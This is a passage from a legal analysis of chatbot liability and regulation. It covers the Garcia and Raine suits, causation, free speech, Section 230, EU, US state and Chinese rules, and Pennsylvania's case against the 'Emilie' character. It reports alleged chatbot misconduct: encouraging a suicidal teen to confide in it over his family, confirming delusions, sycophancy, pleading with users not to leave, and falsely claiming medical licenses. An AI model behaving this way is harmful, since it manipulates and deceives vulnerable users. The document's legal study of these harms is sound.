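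Google also stayed in the case because of the allegations about it. Garcia claimed that Google had developed the underlying model and provided computing power that the app could not have existed without. If so, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Judge Conway also thought Google's internal research could support an inference that it actually knew the product was defective.

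The claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress was the one that failed, although it sounds closest to emotional manipulation. It requires extreme and outrageous conduct, which in Florida usually means offensive physical contact, and everything had happened through a phone. The conduct was also aimed at the boy, and his mother was not there to see it. Ruth would avoid that second problem by suing for her own distress, but she would still have to persuade a judge that begging a widow to stay up was outrageous. That argument seems unlikely to succeed unless the company knew she was in danger.

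Negligence law limits compensation for distress without physical injury. In Florida, someone who suffers only emotional harm usually must show some physical impact to recover damages. States differ on this, and courts have not settled whether psychosis brought on by a chatbot would count as a physical illness. Most people whom a chatbot has only made lonelier or more dependent would struggle to win any compensation.

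### How Garcia ended

After the settlement notice of January 2026, the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants had also agreed to settle four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, KEYT reported. Moen quotes a filing in the New York case that describes a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. A California probate court approved that settlement in July 2026, and a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. The court issued the final dismissal of Garcia's case four days later.

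The case settled before a jury heard the company's side, which left Judge Conway's order as the main ruling on these questions. Other courts may find the order persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### Raine and the California cases

Most current lawsuits concern ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to confide in it rather than his family, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to step in. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

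OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reports that the company blamed the boy's misuse of the chatbot. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI cited terms of use that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back years.

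Misuse is a complete defense only if the company could not have foreseen it. Use of ChatGPT by teenagers is foreseeable, as is use by people in crisis, whom OpenAI counts in its own statistics. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce an award in California, where juries divide responsibility by percentage. If a jury valued a loss at $5 million and assigned 40% of the fault to the user, the company would owe at most $3 million.

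On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 suits from several counties, including *Raine*, as JCCP 5431 (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Coordination puts separate cases before one judge so that lawyers don't have to argue the same questions 12 times, but each plaintiff must still prove their own injury. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all the cases until a new judge took over, which delayed any ruling on whether the claims were legally valid.

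The number of cases has grown quickly. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits in July, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 before him, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest, a Lebanese father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son and romanticized death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and whether it is a product remains a central question in the litigation. Nine state attorneys general have also sued the company, mainly under consumer protection laws.

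Other courts have made narrower rulings. On 13 April 2026 a San Francisco judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend had claimed that ChatGPT fueled his delusions about her. Such an emergency order protects someone while a case continues but does not decide who is liable.

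### Proving that the design was defective

The plaintiffs in California have to identify what was wrong with ChatGPT's design. In a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's order, lawyers for several of them list a memory that stores intimate details, mannerisms that imitate empathy, heightened sycophancy, constant encouragement to keep talking, and round-the-clock availability. Some of these are stronger grounds for a claim than others. Few people defend sycophancy, but many want a chatbot that remembers them, and almost all software is available around the clock.

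States use different tests for a defective design. Some require the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative that would have made the product safer. In California, she can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. She can also win by showing that its design caused her injury, unless the company proves that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. To weigh the two, a jury would consider how likely and how serious the harm was, how much a safer design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product.

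This second test would help Ruth, because the company knows far more than she does about what it could have built. Her lawyer could propose a filter that checks the chatbot's replies when a user says goodbye and replaces any pleas to stay. The filter would use a little computing time for each farewell. The company might argue that some users enjoy needy characters, but it could offer those to adults who ask for them. The success of apps that don't use such tactics would also support her case.

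In federal court, a plaintiff can't use changes made after an injury to prove that the old design was defective, but can use them to show that a safer one was feasible if the company disputes this. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from fixing their products. California's courts allow such evidence in strict liability cases, so OpenAI's improvements to GPT-5 in October 2025 could help a plaintiff more in Judge Schulman's courtroom than in a federal one.

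Failure to warn may be easier to prove than a design defect, but the plaintiff has to show that a warning would have changed the outcome. Garcia could plausibly argue this because a parent who knows about a danger can take away the app. An adult living alone has nobody to do that for her, so Ruth would have to convince a jury that she would have logged off after reading that users can become dependent. A notice that Dr. Hale is an AI probably wouldn't be enough, because such notices did little to change people's reactions in experiments.

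### Causation in cases of suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which broke the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. They made exceptions, for instance when a hospital had custody of the patient. In California, a defendant can also be liable if it caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist the impulse to commit suicide. That rule is harder to apply when the person understood the act and could have stopped.

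In California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only cause. Depression, trouble at school and a chatbot could all have contributed. Chat logs give plaintiffs better evidence than they usually have, because they record what the user wrote and what the chatbot answered, often to the minute. But they don't record conversations at home or what the person would have done without the app. If Adam Raine had been thinking about suicide for years, as OpenAI contends, the jury would have to decide whether ChatGPT made a difference when he was already in danger.

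Causation can differ between claims that arise from the same events. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate's suit, one of the coordinated state cases, alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusions about her. His own estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked for the federal case to be stopped because it overlapped with the state case, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, No. 25-cv-11037. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while the federal case concerns whether it contributed to the suicide, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains. A jury could reasonably find that it contributed to one death but not the other. The headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide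 tied to ChatGPT* overstates the ruling, which decided only that both cases could continue.

Liability is even harder to establish when a chatbot user commits a crime against a stranger. A widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

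### Causation in cases of psychosis

Several of the California plaintiffs are living users who allege that ChatGPT drove them into delusions. When an illness has many possible causes, courts usually want proof that the product can cause the illness and that it did so in the plaintiff. Doctors and scientists have to testify on both points, and a judge can exclude experts whose methods are unreliable.

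Some courts look for evidence that exposure at least doubles the risk. Suppose that ten in 100,000 people develop psychosis in a year, compared with 15 in 100,000 otherwise similar people who use a chatbot heavily. The chatbot would have caused only five of those 15 cases, or a third, so it probably did not cause any particular one. If the rate among heavy users were 25 in 100,000, the chatbot would have caused 15 of the 25 cases, or 60%, and a plaintiff could meet the standard of more likely than not. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for chatbots, and they cannot be calculated from the clinical records described earlier.

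Plaintiffs may do better by claiming that a chatbot worsened an existing illness, as seemed to happen in most of the Vanderbilt cases. American courts hold a defendant responsible for the harm it does to an unusually vulnerable person, even if a healthier person would not have been hurt. The patient could seek compensation for the worsening, such as an extra month in the hospital, but not for the illness itself. The chat logs would help a doctor work out when the patient got worse.

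### The free-speech defense

The First Amendment limits lawsuits as well as statutes, because a court that awards damages for speech is using state power to punish it. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but not that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which express their makers' ideas and have First Amendment protection. She wrote that the company needed to explain how the two were alike and had not. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a language model selects what to remove from a website. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, so the defendants could raise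 the argument again later.

The best argument for the defense is based on the listener's interests. People use chatbots to learn, write and talk through their problems, and those activities seem to deserve protection whoever or whatever produces the words. If a model's output were not speech, the government could forbid chatbots from criticizing it. The free-speech group FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that AI had become an integral tool for communicating and creating knowledge. On its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE calls Judge Conway's treatment of whether the output is speech cursory. The case settled before any appeals court reached that question.

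Some precedent also supports the companies. In 1988 a California appeals court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. A critic of the current lawsuits similarly argues in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that creators should not have to fear liability for harmful behavior by a tiny fraction of their audience.

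Unlike a song, a chatbot's reply is addressed to one person, who may have just written that he wants to die. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told Bloomberg Government that calling something speech does not automatically protect it, and that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defense. In the Florida State University case, the widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

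A later court may well decide that chatbot output is speech, because people have an interest in reading it whether or not a human wrote it. That would not end every case, because a rule requiring companies to check users' ages, or to stop training models on session length, regulates what a company does and doesn't target any particular idea. Someone like Ruth can explain her injury more easily by focusing on what Dr. Hale wrote, but that strengthens the speech defense. Focusing on how the company trained the model weakens that defense, but then she has to show how the training led to her lost sleep.

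### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. This is why people usually can't sue Facebook over another user's post. The protection does not cover anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content.

That exception appears to apply to an AI company, because its model writes each reply. Daily Journal reports the view that Section 230 does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases. Semafor reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework." It also reported that Character.AI had raised Section 230 in *Garcia*, but Judge Conway's order does not mention the statute.

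The best counterargument is that a chatbot arranges material from other people. Users write the prompts, strangers wrote the training text, and a hobbyist may have invented the character. Courts have protected search engines that display short extracts from websites, and in other cases have asked whether the service contributed to what made the content unlawful. The company might have a reasonable defense if a user asked a chatbot to repeat a paragraph he had pasted in. Dr. Hale's plea is different because neither Ruth nor the hobbyist wrote it. The operator could at most claim protection for the character description, which contains no instruction for him to beg.

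### The European Union's new rules

People in the European Union will soon have a clearer way to sue. The new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a law from 1985, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so European courts won't need to decide whether an app counts as one, as Judge Conway did.

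The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health." According to its preamble, this means harm that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. Psychosis or diagnosed depression could qualify, but ordinary loneliness or an hour of lost sleep would not.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The preamble gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The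 company can rebut any of these presumptions. National courts will have to decide how much less proof "likely" requires than their usual standard.

Suppose Ruth lived in Dublin and developed depression that a psychiatrist attributed partly to months of nightly chats. She could ask for the system prompt and the company's tests, and if the company withheld them, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. The company could not use its terms of service to exclude liability. Where national law allows the defense, it might still avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. Now that research on goodbyes and dependence has been published, a company would have trouble arguing this about a chatbot that pleads with its users.

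The preamble also states that information is not a product, which gives companies an argument similar to the one in *Garcia*. They could argue that a harmful conversation is information and that the software worked as intended. A claimant would answer that a tendency to plead or flatter is a property of the trained model, whatever words it produces. No court has yet ruled on either argument under the new directive.

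Current users may still fall under the old rules, which cover harm from any version that was on the market before the deadline, although a substantial update to a model can count as a new product. Each country must also write the directive into its national law. European courts tend to award less than American ones and rarely use juries in civil cases, so a claim in Dublin might be worth less than a weaker one in San Francisco.

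### The proposed AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems count as products. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify them as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Companies that deploy someone else's model could also be liable, for example if they substantially changed it. The bill would also stop developers from using their terms of service to waive these claims.

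The bill's definition of harm is its most important part for emotional manipulation. It includes psychological anguish, and also distortion of a person's behavior that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. That would come closer than any existing tort to covering a user whom a chatbot has talked out of seeing her family. The phrase "highly offensive" would leave a lot for juries to decide, and defendants would certainly challenge the definition as a restriction on speech. Congress's power to define a product doesn't let it override the First Amendment by ordinary statute.

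The bill remains a proposal. States are meanwhile passing laws aimed specifically at companion chatbots, some of which give users a right to sue.

### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

A user who wins a judgment may collect little if the company cannot pay. When Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, federal law automatically paused most private lawsuits against it. Anyone with a claim must now submit it to the bankruptcy court by a deadline, even if she has not yet sued. If the claim is for personal injury or death, she can still have it tried in an ordinary federal court.

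Injured users are usually unsecured creditors, so no particular asset guarantees their payment. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy come first. The company announced in early December that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. As a hypothetical example, if $20 million were left for unsecured creditors owed $100 million, each would get 20 cents on the dollar, and a user with a valid $500,000 claim would receive $100,000.

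The buyer may not have to pay old claims either, because bankruptcy courts can approve a sale of the business free of its past liabilities. The new owner would still be responsible for harm it causes after the sale. Insurance could provide more money if the company's policies cover this kind of injury and earlier settlements have not used them up.

Claimants will therefore look to the other defendants. The pause does not normally protect Google or the two founders, and under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision involving Purdue Pharma, a reorganization plan cannot force claimants to give up claims against people or companies outside the bankruptcy. Judge Conway's ruling that Google might be liable as the maker of a component therefore matters more to claimants now. But she ruled only on allegations, so a new plaintiff would still have to prove what Google contributed and knew.

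Families in the global settlement are probably in a better position than people who haven't yet made a claim, but the terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell who is paying or whether the money has arrived. For a user who is only now connecting an illness with the app, the bankruptcy court's deadline can come well before the usual time limit for an injury claim.

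## Which laws forbid or restrict emotional manipulation by chatbots?

No tort claim is designed for a plea like Dr. Hale's, but lawmakers have begun to write rules about such messages. The rules differ in whom they protect, how much harm someone has to prove and who can act on a breach. To compare them, suppose Ruth says goodnight and the chatbot replies, "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." When her 15-year-old niece, Mia, tries to log off, another character on the same app sends her the same words.

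### The European Union's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act contains two bans that might apply. The manipulation ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. A regulator has to show that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, that it led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect, although the company could argue that a sentence nobody planned was not "purposefully" manipulative.

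The vulnerability ban covers systems that exploit a weakness due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not require a manipulative technique. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out that the regulator still has to prove that the system materially distorted the person's behavior. The regulator must also prove that significant harm was likely. Mia would fall under this ban because of her age. Grief and loneliness are not on the list, so Ruth would probably have to rely on the manipulation ban.

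Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that such fixed categories are a poor fit for companion apps. They describe "emergent vulnerabilities," which develop during the user's relationship with the chatbot. Ruth may have been no more vulnerable than most widows when she downloaded the app, but far more vulnerable after six months of nightly chats.

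One plea from a chatbot at bedtime almost certainly would not meet the threshold of significant harm, but hundreds might if a psychiatrist could connect them to a serious depression. The month-long trials found much smaller effects. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, adopted in February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. One of their examples, according to DLA Piper (2025), is a chatbot that impersonates a friend. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the article differently.

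A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, 7% would be €140 million. For smaller businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

The bans have applied since February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. National authorities handle most enforcement, and many countries were slow to appoint them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. No authority appears to have fined a chatbot company under Article 5 yet. Ruth could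 complain to an authority, but the Act does not give her a claim for compensation.

### California

California's companion chatbot law is nearly the reverse of Article 5, because it gives users a right to sue but does not ban manipulation. The California Legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), described the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks." However, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, deals mainly with suicide prevention, sexual content and notices. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

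Pleading with a user to stay violates none of these duties, so an app could remind Mia to take a break, as the law requires, and then beg her to stay. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support for the bill after legislators made substantial changes at the industry's request.

The law's remedy is stronger than the duties it imposes. Anyone who suffers "injury in fact," meaning some concrete harm, because an operator broke the law can recover legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Fixed damages matter because the dollar value of emotional distress is hard to prove. But a user can recover them only if the operator broke the law, and the farewell message doesn't violate it.

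### Washington and Oregon

State legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Many borrowed from California's law, but some went further. Washington and Oregon passed laws in March that restrict what a companion chatbot may say when a minor tries to leave a conversation. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) applies if the operator knows the user is under 18 or the chatbot is directed to minors. The operator must then take reasonable measures to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. One of the law's eight examples is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account. Others include excessive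 praise meant to prolong use, encouraging minors to keep things from their parents, and asking for purchases to maintain the relationship.

The message to Mia closely matches the example about leaving. Her family would still have to show that the operator knew her age or had aimed the chatbot at minors. According to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, the law does not define this knowledge or require companies to check ages. If Mia had mentioned her tenth-grade homework, a court would have to decide whether the company "knew" she was a minor because its software had processed that sentence.

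The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a test that is easier to meet, because the operator only needs "reason to believe" the user is a minor. The homework might satisfy it. The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent unsolicited messages that simulate distress, loneliness or abandonment when the minor wants to leave, or that otherwise try to "arouse guilt or sympathy." The word "unsolicited" presumably allows a tearful goodbye that the user asked for as part of a game.

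Neither law makes the company automatically liable for one bad reply. If it had tested its characters' farewells and installed a filter that caught 99% of the pleas, it could argue that its measures were reasonable even though one plea still reached Mia. A company that had never checked for such pleas could not make that argument.

The two laws also cover different products. Oregon's definition is nearly the same as New York's narrow one. Washington's law covers a chatbot that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, so a general assistant with memory is more likely to fall under it. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* notes that both states struggled to separate companion chatbots from customer-service bots.

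In Oregon, Mia could sue for her actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If each message counted, 30 nights of pleading, at one message a night, would come to $30,000.

Washington instead treats a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice under its Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general can enforce that act, and so can individuals, but only for injury to their business or property, which Washington's courts have interpreted to exclude emotional distress. Mia might recover a subscription fee but probably nothing for a month of guilt. (The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists statutory damages for California and Washington, but the texts provide them in California and Oregon.)

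Both states' rules on farewells protect only minors, so they don't cover Ruth, who is an adult. A White House executive order of December 2025 discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors as a result. The evidence of harm doesn't support such a sharp distinction between minors and adults. Most participants in the trials and most patients in the clinical records were adults, and JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors.

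### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone furthest in regulating how companion chatbots treat adults. On 10 April 2026, five government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered it unclear whether the December 2025 draft would cover virtually all chatbots or only companions. The final version excludes customer service, work assistants and similar tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

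*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, contains several rules that bear on Ruth's case. Article 8 prohibits pandering to users so much that it induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also prohibits using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. Both rules seem to require proof of some harm, though the text does not require the harm to be "significant," as Europe's does. Article 10 forbids the company to make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence a goal of the service.

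Article 19 applies most directly to the farewell. When a user asks to leave through an on-screen control, a voice command or a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and must not obstruct her by continuing the interaction. Nobody has to prove harm, manipulation or the user's age. The company might argue that "I'm going to bed" is conversation and not a keyword, but it would have trouble claiming that its app hadn't detected a goodbye if the app responded by pleading with her to stay.

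Other provisions ban virtual partners and relatives for minors and require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. A provider must also submit a safety assessment before it launches a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

The fines under China's Measures are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts them at roughly $1,500 to $15,000 for serious breaches or a refusal to correct them, and at most about $30,000 if someone's life or health is harmed. These amounts apply where no other law sets a penalty. A large company would worry more about being ordered to suspend its service, or about app stores, which must act against apps that break the rules, such as by warning, suspending or removing them. The Measures don't give users a right to sue, and Latham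 & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to apply to companies based abroad.

### Comparing the answers

The table applies each law to the same message, and treats the Washington and Oregon laws as if they were already in force.

| Law | Does it forbid the message to Ruth, 61? | And to Mia, 15? | Who can act | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely, but her age counts as a vulnerability | National authorities | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
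| California | No | No | Injured users, for other breaches | $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
| Washington | No | Yes, if the operator knows her age or aims the chatbot at minors | Attorney general; users who lose money or property | Penalties, court orders, damages |
| Oregon | No | Yes, if the operator has reason to believe she is a minor | Injured users | $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
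| China | Probably | Probably | Government agencies | Orders to correct or suspend the service; small fines |

"Yes" in the Washington and Oregon rows means that the company must take reasonable measures to prevent the message.

The laws apply differently if the chatbot writes, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." In the Jessie experiment, such messages kept people longest and annoyed them least. Oregon's farewell clause would not cover this message, because it arouses curiosity rather than guilt or sympathy. Washington's list only gives examples, so a court could treat the message as a technique for prolonging an emotional relationship, though it would have to read the examples a little broadly. Legislators in both states have mostly banned the tactics that people find offensive rather than the most effective ones. China's Article 19 covers the message as easily as the plea, since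 both continue a conversation that the user has asked to end.

### The model bill and Congress

A draft law from three advocacy groups addresses the problem by changing companies' incentives. In early 2026 the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay released the People-First Model Chatbot Bill for states to copy. More than 70 organizations have endorsed it, and legislators have introduced it in several states. EPIC says it would treat chatbots as products, set standards for liability when they injure people, and stop companies from using chats to target advertising. It would also ban companies from training chatbots on minors' messages and require adults' consent for training on theirs.

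The advertising rule would make an extra half hour of conversation less valuable to a company that sells ads. It would have less effect on an app like Ruth's if the company earns money from subscriptions, since a user who feels needed may be more likely to renew. Users would then depend mainly on the liability rules for protection, and Ruth would again have to show that the app injured her.

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, when JCOTS reviewed the pending bills. The KIDS Act, which covers many kinds of online services, had passed the House. For chatbots, it would require disclosures, crisis resources and break reminders for minors. The GUARD Act would forbid minors to use AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. As JCOTS summarizes them, neither bill contains a rule about pleading with a user who wants to leave, although the GUARD Act would bar Mia from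 using an AI companion.

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. The SAFE BOTs Act would require similar notices for minors and, according to JCOTS, would block state laws "covering the same matters." Companies and states could dispute whether that includes the farewell rules in Washington and Oregon, because the bill's own duties concern notices, crisis referrals, sexual material, drugs and gambling. A company would say that Congress had settled how chatbots should treat minors, and a state would reply that Congress had not regulated manipulation. The executive order of December 2025 cannot override state laws by itself, because a president has no power to repeal a state's statute.

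### Objections to the laws

Company lawyers complain most readily about vague wording. JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* warns that Oregon's bill combines undefined terms with damages of $1,000 per violation, so a business might break the law without realizing it applied. If an app sent one unlawful plea to each of 10,000 minors, damages would total $10 million. JCOTS adds that, without an agency to write detailed rules, nobody can clarify terms such as "reasonable efforts" before a dispute arises.

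This objection is strong against some provisions and weak against others. Washington's ban on "excessive praise" leaves a company unsure how often a chatbot may compliment a teenager on her poem. The farewell rules are much clearer because they are triggered by an event that software can detect, and they name the emotions the reply must not simulate.

The free-speech objection is more serious in the United States. Oregon's rule depends on what a message expresses, and courts are usually suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. In 2011, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. A state could answer that a company's message urging a customer to keep chatting is closer to a misleading sales pitch, which the First Amendment does not protect. JCOTS thinks it is too early to know whether companies will challenge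 the state laws on this ground.

A rule about how users can leave a chat, like China's, would be easier to defend because it applies whatever the message says. JCOTS recommends a similar rule for Virginia that would let users of all ages leave without manipulative obstacles. But the article of China's Measures that bans psychological manipulation also bans content that goes against "core socialist values," which shows why people distrust governments that regulate what chatbots say.

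Some people also fear that these laws will take away companion chatbots that help people. Teo and colleagues write that most documented interactions with companions have not been harmful, and that a companion needs some human-like warmth to be a companion. They add that this warmth comes largely from the language itself, so developers may not be able to remove it completely. A law that required chatbots to be cold would therefore be hard to obey and might leave some lonely people worse off.

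Some rules take more away from users than others. Hardly anyone needs a chatbot that begs, and Ruth could keep everything else about Dr. Hale's company without the plea. Washington's list also includes prompting a minor to return for emotional support, which might stop a wellness app from prompting a depressed 16-year-old to check in tomorrow. The GUARD Act and China's ban on virtual partners for minors go further because they remove good relationships as well as bad ones.

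## Who answers in law when a chatbot deceives?

Most of the rules on emotional manipulation are new, and several protect only minors. Laws against deceiving customers are much older and cover adults too. They have to deal with chatbots that tell users something false, as Dr. Hale does when he claims a medical license, and with companies that mislead the public about their chatbots. Suppose the page where Ruth downloaded her app promised "a safe place to talk, day or night," although the company's own tests had shown that its characters gave dangerous advice about medicines. Ruth may have believed both claims. Her chat log and a list of licensed doctors would be enough to disprove Dr. Hale's, but disproving the company's would require getting hold of its tests.

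### The test for a deceptive practice

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out the usual American test in a 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and that is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. Many state laws use roughly the same test.

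Dr. Hale's license claim does fairly badly on this test. If a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it, so a company selling an app to bereaved people could not assume that its users were skeptical and well rested. The FTC also presumes that health claims are material. The company could point to a notice that the characters are fictional, but small print does not usually cure a plainly false statement made elsewhere.

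The test doesn't require intent to deceive. A court can therefore look only at the likely effect of a chatbot's words, without deciding whether a language model has intentions. Iowa's statute explicitly exempts the attorney general, in most cases, from having to prove intent, reliance or loss to get a court order or refunds for customers. Some states require a little more. In Kansas, many of the listed deceptive practices require that the business knew, or had reason to know, that its statement was false.

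It is less clear whose statement the license claim was. The company will say that a fictional character made it, and a regulator will say that the company sold access to the character and ran the software that wrote the claim. The regulator seems to have the better argument, because only the company could have prevented the claim.

### Pennsylvania's case against "Emilie"

Pennsylvania avoided parts of this test by suing Character Technologies under the state's medical licensing law on 1 May 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes the investigation behind the suit. The details below are the state's allegations.

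An investigator in Harrisburg opened a free Character.AI account and searched for "psychiatry," which brought up a large number of characters. He chose Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April. (That is a count of interactions, so the number of people was probably lower.)

He said he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot, Emilie, mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could do the assessment itself, to see whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practiced for seven years and registered as a specialist in Britain. He asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania too. It answered, "I actually am licensed in PA," and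 gave the number PS306189, which the state says is not a valid medical license.

The petition doesn't allege that Emilie hurt anyone. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids practicing medicine, or offering to, without a license, and it lets the medical board ask a court to stop the practice without showing that "any person is individually injured." The investigator knew he was talking to a chatbot, so he could hardly have won damages for being deceived, but the board can still use his transcript.

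Legislators wrote the act with people in mind, and a chatbot is not a person, so the petition alleges that the company itself practices medicine by letting a character pose as a licensed doctor when it talks to the public. Newsday reports that the state wants an order to stop the chatbots "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery." A judge might accept this theory, or might think that hosting a character that claims to be a doctor is different from practicing medicine.

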